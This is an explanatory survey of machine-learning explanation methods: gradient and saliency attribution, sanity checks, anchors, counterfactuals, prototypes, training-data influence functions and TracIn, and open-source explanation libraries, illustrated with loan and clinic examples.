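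Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, erasing up to 20 percent of the pixels in each to turn one digit into another. Erasing the pixels RevealCancel picked out changed the network's output most. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation, the problem integrated gradients was meant to solve, was rare in this network.

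The DeepLIFT paper also describes a network trained on artificial DNA sequences containing two short planted patterns. One task was to detect whether both were present. Integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes missed the relevance of one pattern, and using RevealCancel in the final layers corrected this. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of pictures because the relevant patterns were known in advance. But detecting whether both patterns are present is much like taking a minimum, which is the case RevealCancel was designed for.

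### Two networks, one function

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance. Their example consists of two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The outputs are the same for every input. If x₁ is below 1 both are zero, and otherwise both subtract 1 from x₁ and then subtract whatever x₂ contributes. At (3, 1), each gives 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are:

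| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, f and g | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), f | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), g | 2 | −1 |

Training might arrive at either network depending on its random starting point, and a user would then see different explanations for identical behaviour.

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), from DeepLIFT's developers, acknowledges the lack of invariance as a tradeoff for avoiding a numerical integral, and says that the method could give "slightly different results" for equivalent networks. In the table, the credit for x₂ doubles, which is more than a slight difference, although the example isn't meant to be typical. How much this difference matters depends on the purpose. The objection is strong when explaining a decision to an applicant, because only the function matters there. An engineer who wants to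 know how this particular network reaches its output might reasonably accept an answer that depends on the network's internal structure.

### Grad-CAM

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT score individual pixels, so their maps tend to look speckled. Grad-CAM gives a smoother map by using gradients on the activations of a layer inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability researchers later used gradients on internal activations for other purposes.

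Image classifiers of the time consisted mostly of convolutional layers. Each filter in such a layer scans the image for one kind of pattern and produces a grid, called a channel, that records where it found the pattern and how strongly. Deeper layers respond to larger things, such as ears or wheels, and still keep track of where they are. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore use the last convolutional layer. They take the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of every channel Aᵏ and average it over the Z cells of that channel:

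αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The average αₖ measures how much channel k counts towards the class. The map is the weighted sum of the channels with negative values set to zero:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

If an ear channel has a weight of 2 and a wheel channel has a weight of −1, the map for "cat" highlights the ears but not the wheels.

Grad-CAM's map is coarse. For VGG-16, a widely used classifier, it has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. It can show that the network used a cat's head but not whether the stripes or the whiskers mattered. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the map by one from guided backpropagation, an older method that computes gradients but discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. They call the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

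In the first of two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 43 workers saw maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and said which of the two each map depicted. They were right 61.23 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 percent with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would be right about half the time, so Guided Grad-CAM was a clear improvement, but accuracy was still fairly modest.

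In the second study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, a less accurate network, on images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated how reliable the networks seemed relative to each other on a scale from −2 to +2. VGG-16 scored 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. Workers could evidently tell from the maps which network was better, but they could do this nearly as well without Grad-CAM.

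Grad-CAM also helped to reveal bias in a dataset. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 images of each from a search engine. Its accuracy on new images was only 82 percent, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the team balanced the sexes in the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90 percent.

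Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network assigned a probability above 99.99 percent to "airliner" and about 10⁻²⁰ to "boxer". Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the animals. The researchers count this as robustness, but it also means that a clear map of a dog is not evidence that the network predicts a dog.

### Making the maps look better

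SmoothGrad reduces the speckle in gradient maps by averaging. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to an image many times, compute a map for each copy and take the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" (2017) proposes averaging the gradient maps of many copies of an image, each with random noise added. It recommends noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. The procedure works with any gradient method, including integrated gradients. The paper argues that a network's gradient changes sharply between images that look identical to a person, so its value at a single point means little. It also acknowledges that the network might really use the scattered pixels highlighted in an unsmoothed map, in which case smoothing would hide them.

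According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), smoothing also adds noise to the map, because about 12.6 percent of the noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range.

XRAI, which Google researchers published in 2019, divides an image into segments, adds up the integrated gradients in each and highlights the highest-scoring regions. It uses both a black and a white baseline.

Researchers mostly judged such improvements by eye. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images themselves. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) showed 13 people pairs of maps for 250 images and asked which map better described the object. Its own maps scored 109.69 points and Grad-CAM's scored 56.08. The paper presents this as evidence of greater trust in the model, but a person can judge which map better describes the object without knowing anything about the network.

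### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the map at each stage. Random weights contain nothing learned from the training data, so a map that explained why the trained network classified an image as a bird should change.

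| Method | Map after the weights are randomized |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Barely changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Barely changes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Object still visible, but positive and negative values are scrambled |

Their second test shuffled the training labels instead of changing the weights. They trained networks to memorise over 95 percent of the shuffled labels, then compared the resulting maps with those of normally trained networks. The maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

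The cause of the integrated gradients result is easy to see in a linear model with random weights. The gradient is pure noise, but integrated gradients with a black baseline multiplies that noise by the image, which produces a grainy copy of the photograph. If the display shows only the size of each value and drops the sign, a viewer sees a bird and may take it for an explanation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the sign matters. When signs were included, the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomization fell to about zero as soon as the last layer was random.

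Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model, and found that this output looked much like the maps from guided backpropagation. They attributed the similarity to convolution, because even a single convolutional layer with one filter responds differently at an edge than in a uniform area.

This casts doubt on the Grad-CAM studies, whose results came from Guided Grad-CAM. Workers preferred VGG-16 to AlexNet by a full point when shown guided backpropagation maps, which barely depend on the weights. The two networks differ in design as well as training, so the workers may have been responding to the design.

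### What a pass is worth

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images used. In a photograph with one object on a plain background, a map has little else to highlight, so trained and random networks may give similar maps for that reason alone. The paper's images contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit and another learns to name the shape. Guided backpropagation then highlights the right object for each trained network and gives a different map for a random one. Both guided backpropagation and plain gradients pass the test, and the paper concludes that it gives no reason to prefer either method.

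The two findings are compatible. Guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned when the image offers a choice, but somebody debugging an ordinary photograph classifier still can't rely on it to reveal broken weights. The 2021 result undermines the habit of sorting methods into good and bad based on the original test, but the habit has lasted. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, restates the 2018 failures and lists both tests among the standard ways to evaluate a method, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to networks that locate objects as well as name them.

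Passing these tests proves less than failing them. A program that used the network's weights to seed a pattern of random dots would pass the weight test and explain nothing. Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as a way to rule methods out, but *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats a pass as evidence for its new image model, HiT. HiT's maps change a great deal when the weights are random, and the paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", although the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

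## Explaining by rules, counterfactuals and examples

LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods give each feature a score. The refused applicant who earns 40, owes 30 and has five years in the job can learn from these scores that debt lowered the model's output by 8 points. The applicant might also want to know what would have secured the loan, and the bank might want to know which other applicants the model would refuse, or which old loans led to this refusal. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers developed other kinds of explanation to answer such questions.

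### Anchors

LIME's inventors worried that people apply its explanations to cases they don't fit. Someone who sees that "not" counted in favour of "This movie is not bad" may expect it to count in favour of other reviews too. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, therefore replaced the linear formula with a rule, such as "the review contains 'not' and 'bad'". A rule is an anchor if the prediction almost always stays the same while the rule holds, whatever happens to the rest of the input. Two quantities describe a rule A for an input x:

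precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A)

coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A)

Here z is a perturbed copy of x. For text, the copies replace words with others of the same part of speech. For tabular data, the copies satisfy the rule's conditions and their other values come from real records. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and prefer the anchor with the highest coverage.

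Suppose a clinic calls in anyone who scores 5 or more on the sickness model, and the four combinations of symptoms are equally common. A patient with both symptoms scores 2 and gets no call. "Fever" has a precision of only ½ for this outcome, because half the people with a fever have no cough, score 5 and get a call. It is therefore not an anchor, and neither is "cough", which has the same precision. The rule "fever and cough" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of ¼. It shows that the outcome depends on the combination of symptoms, which SHAP's attribution of 1 point to each symptom does not show.

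Trying every rule would take too long, so the search adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten most precise candidates after each round. It estimates a rule's precision by running the model on altered copies of the input that satisfy the rule. To limit the number of runs, it uses a multi-armed bandit method. It repeatedly samples the candidate with the best average so far and the other candidate whose precision could plausibly be highest, until the second can no longer be much better than the first. Adding a condition can't increase a rule's coverage, so the search also drops any candidate that covers less than the best anchor found so far.

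For boosted trees trained on data from LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender, one anchor was a credit score of 649 or less, which was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For scores between 649 and 699, the anchor also included the size of the loan.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students predicted what a model would do on new cases and could answer "I don't know". After seeing one explanation, they did as follows:

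| Task | Correct with LIME | Correct with anchors | Answered with LIME | Answered with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 68.3% | 100% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Rearrest after prison | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Questions about picture 1 | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Questions about picture 2 | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

The "correct" columns include only the cases a student chose to answer. Students took 4 to 14 seconds per prediction with anchors and 9 to 29 seconds with LIME, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors.

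Anchors clearly helped students know when not to guess. But multiplying the share of cases answered by accuracy suggests that in every task, students with LIME gave more right answers and also more wrong ones. In the income task, they were right in about 61 percent of all cases, compared with 43 percent for students with anchors. In the rearrest task, students with LIME were just as accurate as those with anchors after one explanation and answered twice as many cases. After a second explanation, accuracy with LIME fell to 72.9 percent, while accuracy with anchors was 95.8 percent. Anchors therefore suit situations in which a wrong guess is worse than no guess.

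The main weakness of anchors is their narrow coverage. For a neural network that predicted rearrest, the average anchor applied to 1.1 percent of the test cases. When a model gave a man a 57 percent chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine conditions, including his race, age and occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more informative so close to the decision boundary. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found that anchors kept their high precision on all the tree models it tested, but that their coverage was low for LightGBM models.

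The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, adds that anchors require continuous features to be divided into bins, so the thresholds can be arbitrary. By definition, the method should find the rule with the widest coverage, but according to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), an analysis of anchors for text, the default version looks for the shortest rule, on the grounds that short rules tend to cover more.

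### What would have got the loan

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different about their circumstances to change a decision. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 is denied a loan but would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. They argued that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains no binding right to an explanation, and that companies have reasons to keep their models secret. A counterfactual can help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without the company having to disclose how the model works.

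To find a counterfactual x′ for an input x, a program minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term pulls the model's output towards the desired output y′, and the second keeps x′ close to x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance as

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely feature k varies in the data.

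The bank's applicant scores 26 and needs 30. Earning 8 thousand more would add the missing 4 points, and so would owing 5 thousand less or staying in the job two more years. The program divides each change by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and recommends the change with the smallest result. If the MADs are 10 thousand for income, 10 thousand for debt and 2 for years in the job, the distances are 0.8, 0.5 and 1, so the program recommends owing 5 thousand less. If debts vary half as much among the bank's customers, the distance for debt doubles to 1 and the program recommends earning 8 thousand more, even though the applicant and the model are the same.

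Measuring distance as the sum of absolute changes favours solutions that alter few features. With squared changes in raw units, the solution would be for the applicant to earn 0.4 thousand more, owe 0.7 thousand less and wait 1.6 years, which is harder to act on.

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They asked what changes to these inputs would give each student an average predicted score. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but the first answers included values such as 0.3 and −1. Restricting race to 0 or 1 fixed this, but a poorly scaled distance then produced a grade average of −1.6 for one student. With the MAD distance, the answers were readable. For one Black student, the answer was that an exam score of 33.5 and being white would have given an average prediction.

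A counterfactual that changes a person's race gives advice nobody can follow, but it does reveal that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. It describes only one way of changing the outcome, and others may involve race.

### Several answers, not all of them possible

Because many counterfactuals may be equally good, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, generate a set of them. Their method, DiCE, chooses k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ that minimise

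(1/k) Σ loss(cᵢ) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The loss is zero once a prediction is safely on the desired side, so pushing it further does not reduce the loss. The determinant rewards variety. For two counterfactuals at distance d, it is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical and ¾ if they are 1 apart.

One LendingClub borrower had an income of $69,996, 26 years of credit history and a loan grade of D, and the model predicted a default. DiCE produced four alternatives:

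- income of $61,477, grade B, and a purchase instead of debt as the loan's purpose
- ten years in work instead of seven, income of $83,280, one open account instead of four, 23 years of credit history, grade A, and a home in Texas instead of New York
- ten years in work, income of $69,798, 40 years of credit history and grade A
- ten years in work, income of $130,572, grade A, and renting instead of having a mortgage

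All four counterfactuals change the loan grade, which LendingClub assigns and the borrower can't choose. The second also shortens the credit history. The first lowers the borrower's income, which is possible but odd advice. The counterfactuals are more useful to somebody checking the model than to the borrower, because they show how heavily the model relies on LendingClub's grade.

Users can stop DiCE from changing certain features, but it can still produce impossible combinations. On US census data, over a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without making the person older. Mothilal and colleagues filter out such cases using rules that the user supplies about which features affect which. Another method, actionable recourse, also prevents changes to fixed features, though the version that *Introducing User Feedback-based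 Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (2024) tested works with logistic regression.

Wachter and colleagues avoid causal models because they are hard to build and explain. That choice is defensible if the applicant wants to check the bank's records for an error, since a mistake in one field needn't affect the others, but less so if the counterfactual serves as advice. Such advice also assumes that the bank will still be using the same model when the applicant reapplies.

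Mothilal and colleagues describe counterfactuals as always truthful about the model because they report its actual outputs, whereas LIME approximates them. This holds only if the search finds a valid counterfactual. DiCE did so nearly every time on the four datasets in the original paper, but *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that the valid share fell as low as 68 percent on hospital triage data. *DiCE-Extended* (2025) found that models performed notably worse on DiCE's counterfactuals than on the original data, and interprets this as a sign that some counterfactuals don't match the models' decision boundaries.

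Mothilal and colleagues also used the counterfactuals to train a very simple classifier, to stand in for a person guessing how the model behaves near the original input. With four counterfactuals on the census data, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.44, compared with 0.19 for LIME. They left tests with people for future work.

### What is missing from the input

*Explanations based on the Missing*, by Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues at IBM (2018), takes a related approach that includes absent features in the explanation. It uses two terms from medicine. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough for the same classification. A pertinent negative is something that must be absent for that classification. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. The absence of phlegm and chills points to flu, so phlegm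 and chills are pertinent negatives.

In the clinic example, a person with only a fever gets a call. The fever is the pertinent positive, and a cough is the pertinent negative because adding it would lower the score to 2 and cancel the call.

To find a pertinent negative, the program looks for an addition δ that minimises

c · g(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The function g falls as another class overtakes the original one. The next two terms keep the addition small and limited to a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild real examples, so the last term penalises altered inputs that don't look like the training data. For pertinent positives, a similar search can only keep or remove what is already in the input. In one test on handwritten digits, the pertinent negative for a 3 was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have made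 the network classify the digit as a 5.

The method needs a value that means "absent". Black pixels work for digits on a black background, but an applicant's income has no such value, so the user has to choose a baseline here too.

### Typical and untypical cases

A bank might also explain its model by showing examples from the data behind it. One kind of example is a prototype, a record that represents many others. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that prototypes alone oversimplify the data. Their method, MMD-critic, therefore also picks criticisms, which are records that the prototypes represent badly.

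MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of records differ. It relies on a kernel k, a function that says how similar two records are. For n records xᵢ and m prototypes zⱼ, the squared discrepancy is

(1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

with each sum running over all pairs. The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many records, and the last one penalises prototypes that resemble each other. MMD-critic adds prototypes one at a time, always choosing the one that reduces the discrepancy most.

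Take four borrowers who owe 10, 15, 20 and 60, and let similarity fall steadily from 1 for equal debts to 0 for debts that are 10 or more apart. The average similarity to all four borrowers, counting the borrower's own, is 0.375 for the first, 0.5 for the second, 0.375 for the third and 0.25 for the last. The borrower who owes 15 becomes the prototype. To find a criticism, MMD-critic compares each borrower's average similarity to the data with the average similarity to the prototypes:

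| Debt | Similarity to the data | Similarity to the prototype | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.375 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| 20 | 0.375 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The borrower who owes 60 has the largest gap and becomes the criticism. When MMD-critic selects several criticisms, an extra term keeps them from being near copies of each other.

MMD-critic treats all its prototypes as equally important. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each one a non-negative weight. With two prototypes, ProtoDash chooses the borrowers who owe 15 and 60 and gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.25. The unusual borrower now appears as a prototype with a low weight, so a single list can cover both typical and unusual borrowers. ProtoDash uses a gradient to pick the next prototype, which is faster than testing every candidate in full. It can also choose records from one dataset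 to represent another, so a bank could look for past borrowers who resemble this month's applicants.

Kim and colleagues report a pilot study in which the selected examples helped people understand the data. But neither selection method has to use the bank's model. Unless the kernel uses the model's predictions or internal activations, the examples explain the data rather than the model, so two banks with the same records and opposite lending policies would get the same prototypes. The choice of kernel also determines which borrowers count as similar.

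Gurumoorthy and colleagues rank 40 US health questionnaires by how well each represents the others. They describe one result as showing that early childhood most affects income. Their method doesn't justify this claim, because similar patterns of answers don't establish an effect, though they cite a separate study that supports it.

### Which training examples made the difference

Influence functions connect a model's prediction to its training data. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) ask how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. Retraining the model without each example in turn would give the exact answer, but with 20,000 examples it would mean training 20,000 models.

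They start from the fact that training minimises the average loss R(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters and the loss L measures the error on one example. At the trained parameters θ̂, the gradient of R is therefore zero. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). The parameters move by some small amount Δ, and at the new minimum the gradient must again be zero:

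∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small Δ, the first term is approximately HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R. The second is approximately ε∇L(z, θ̂). Solving for Δ gives

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the change in that loss:

change in test loss ≈ −ε ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z from n training examples corresponds to ε = −1/n. A positive result then means the test loss would rise without z, so z was helpful.

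The simplest model predicts the same number for everybody. Trained on the values 2, 4 and 9 with half the squared error as its loss, it predicts their mean, 5. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so by the formula, removing the 9 changes the prediction by −4/3. The actual change is −2, from 5 to 3. With a thousand values and the same gradient, the formula would give −4/1000 and the actual change would be −4/999.

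The hardest part to compute is H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid building the Hessian by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient. They use repeated products of H with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They do this once per test example and then combine the result with the gradient of every training example.

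In one experiment, Koh and Liang trained a model on records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of them had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who hadn't returned, leaving three returns among four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Inspecting the coefficients didn't reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But when they computed how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

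They also flipped the labels of 10 percent of the emails in a spam dataset, then ranked the emails by how much each one influenced the model's loss on that same email. Checking emails in this order found the flipped labels sooner than checking the highest-loss emails first or checking at random.

An attacker can also use influence. Koh and Liang made a change too small to see in one of 1,800 training photographs and flipped a network's prediction for 57 percent of the 591 test images they targeted. With ten altered photographs, they flipped the prediction for all but one.

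### TracIn

TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), tracks changes in the loss during training, so it doesn't need the Hessian. A training step of size η on example z moves the parameters against the gradient of its loss. This reduces the loss on a test example z′ by about η∇L(z) · ∇L(z′), which is positive if the two gradients point in roughly the same direction. TracIn adds up these reductions over all the steps that used z.

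The idea resembles integrated gradients, and Sundararajan worked on both. Integrated gradients adds up changes in the output on the way from a baseline to an input, and TracIn adds up changes in the loss on the way from the untrained to the trained model. In the idealised version, the influences of all the training examples sum to the total fall in the test loss. Replaying every training step is impractical, so the usual version sums over a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

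TracInCP(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ)

TracIn and influence functions can score duplicate training examples differently. If the bank's training data contains the same loan twice, removing one copy changes the model little, so an influence function may rate each copy as unimportant. TracIn scores each copy by how much the training steps that used it changed the loss on the prediction being explained, so both copies can still score high.

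Garima and colleagues mislabelled 10 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. TracIn placed more than 80 percent of the mislabelled images in the first fifth of its ranking, while the other methods, including influence functions, placed less than half there. Both TracIn and influence functions used only the network's last layer in this test. For influence functions, this was because the full Hessian required too much computation. The test is a good measure of how well TracIn helps clean data. It is weaker evidence that TracIn can identify the training examples responsible for a prediction on a different image, because the test ranks images by their influence on their own loss.

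*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the idealised version of TracIn assumes one training example per step, which would be far too slow in practice. Relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). TracIn can also overestimate the influence of outliers with very large gradients, according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024).

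### Are influence estimates fragile?

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss is convex, meaning it has a single valley, and that training has reached its minimum. Deep networks satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a convolutional network that had only 2,616 parameters and hadn't finished training, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss.

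*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested influence functions on larger networks. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and they were highly imprecise on ImageNet. The results also depended on the choice of test examples and on weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) found that small changes to the test image alter the influence scores, and more so for inputs with many dimensions.

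Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the experiments behind the 2020 results in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and suggested that the validation procedure may cause some of the apparent fragility. This is plausible because the procedure requires retraining a network without one example, and two training runs of a deep network can differ for reasons unrelated to that example. If so, the low correlations partly reflect noise from retraining. This doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, though, and a developer who can't check them against retraining has little reason to trust the exact ranking.

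Influence functions assume a tiny change to the training data, so their estimates can be inaccurate when groups of examples are removed. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term, which brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models. Researchers have since adapted influence methods to large language models.

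### Who can use which explanation

| Explanation | What it needs | Main cost | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Model outputs and a source of perturbed copies | Many model runs per prediction | Predict similar decisions |
| Counterfactual | Model outputs, usually gradients too | A new search per prediction | Change something or contest the decision |
| Prototypes and criticisms | A dataset and a kernel | Comparing records with each other | Get to know the data and find unusual cases |
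| Influential examples | Training data, parameters and gradients | A gradient for every training example, plus the Hessian or several checkpoints | Correct the data and retrain |

An auditor who can only query a model can still compute anchors, given suitable data for generating altered copies of the input. The original DiCE needs gradients, so it can't explain a random forest or a model whose vendor keeps its internals secret. Influence functions and TracIn are practical mainly for the developer, who holds the training data. They identify influential training examples, and a refused loan applicant could do little with a list of other people's loans, even if the bank were free to share it.

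*MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search for anchors by reusing rules found for earlier inputs. The review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) still describes DiCE as well suited to finance and healthcare. It also covers CFNOW, which handles tables, images and text. CFNOW first finds any input that changes the decision, then improves it.

*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) combines several explanation methods, which requires a score per feature from each, so it converts anchors into scores. A condition's score is the share of records it excludes. If 90 percent of the bank's customers owe less than 30, "owes 30 or more" scores 0.9. The score measures how rare such a debt is, which may differ from how much the applicant's debt affected the model's prediction.

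## Open-source explanation libraries

Open-source libraries save users most of the work of writing a separate program for each explanation method, such as SHAP, anchors or influence functions. They provide the same interface for many kinds of model, supply default settings for choices the original papers leave open, and draw the plots. The defaults matter as much as the algorithms, because a user who never sets LIME's kernel width still gets explanations that depend on it.

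### Three lines of code

PyPI, the index from which Python users install packages, carries an introduction to the SHAP library. Its main example is an XGBoost model that predicts house prices in California. Once the model has finished training, an explanation takes three lines:

```
explainer = shap.Explainer(model)
shap_values = explainer(X)
shap.plots.waterfall(shap_values[0])
```

`shap.Explainer` wraps the model and selects a suitable algorithm, here Tree SHAP. Calling the explainer on X, a table of houses, returns one number per feature for each house. The waterfall plot shows the numbers for a single house as bars that lead from the average output to the prediction, red for features that raise the price and blue for those that lower it. For the refused loan applicant, the plot would start at 39, drop 8 points for debt and 5 for income, and end at 26.

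This code includes no background data, so SHAP computes path-dependent values, not interventional ones. If the user supplies a large background table, SHAP may use only a sample of it. Since version 0.52, according to its release notes, SHAP logs a message when it samples the table, but Python hides messages of that level by default.

The default settings also determine the units of the contributions. If the bank used an XGBoost classifier to predict whether borrowers will default, the contributions would add up to the log-odds of default rather than the probability. A contribution of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but a probability of 1 percent to only 2.7 percent.

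By default, the summary plot for a whole dataset ranks features by the sum of their absolute SHAP values, so a feature that changes one predicted price by $100,000 ranks the same as one that changes a hundred predicted prices by $1,000 each.

### From lime to Alibi

In *Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) compared 27 packages for R, a programming language popular with statisticians, and also listed six Python libraries. They date the first release of lime, the package from LIME's inventors, to March 2016. The package implements only LIME and works with any classifier that returns probabilities.

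ELI5, short for "Explain like I'm 5", followed in September. Mikhail Korobov and Konstantin Lopuhin built it around two commands, one that shows the weights of a whole model and another that breaks down a single prediction. Analytics Vidhya's *6 Python Libraries to Interpret Machine Learning Models and Build Trust* describes both commands.

Scott Lundberg's SHAP library came out in December 2016, five months before the SHAP paper. It has separate explainers for several kinds of model, including trees, neural networks and linear models, and uses the slower Kernel SHAP for the rest. The company DataScience.com released Skater in May 2017. Skater combined local and global explanations with some interpretable models. It used the company's modified copy of lime, according to Ecosyste.ms' *conda-forge.org : ds-lime*.

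Two general explanation libraries for R appeared within two weeks of each other in early 2018. Christoph Molnar's iml offers permutation importance, partial dependence, surrogate models and Shapley values. *DALEX* (Biecek, 2018) puts more emphasis on comparing models. It requires only that a model have a function that returns numerical predictions. The user wraps that function together with validation data, and every method works on the wrapper and returns a table. A single plotting command draws the results for several models on the same chart.

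Biecek's example compares a linear model and a random forest that predict apartment prices with equal mean squared error. The forest makes more small errors but also a few very large ones, and a tenth of its errors exceed the linear model's largest. The partial dependence plots show that the forest has learned a curved relationship between price and construction year. The linear model can't represent this curve, and construction year has almost no importance in it. Neither the error score nor an explanation of only one model would have revealed this difference. The same group later wrote a Python version, *dalex* (2020), which also covers fairness.

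Google's What-If Tool lets people examine a model with very little programming. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes the aim as letting users test models in hypothetical situations. *Towards Responsible AI* (2022) describes three screens: one for editing individual records, one showing performance and fairness measures, and one summarising the features. A user can, for example, change an applicant's debt and see the new prediction, or ask for a counterfactual.

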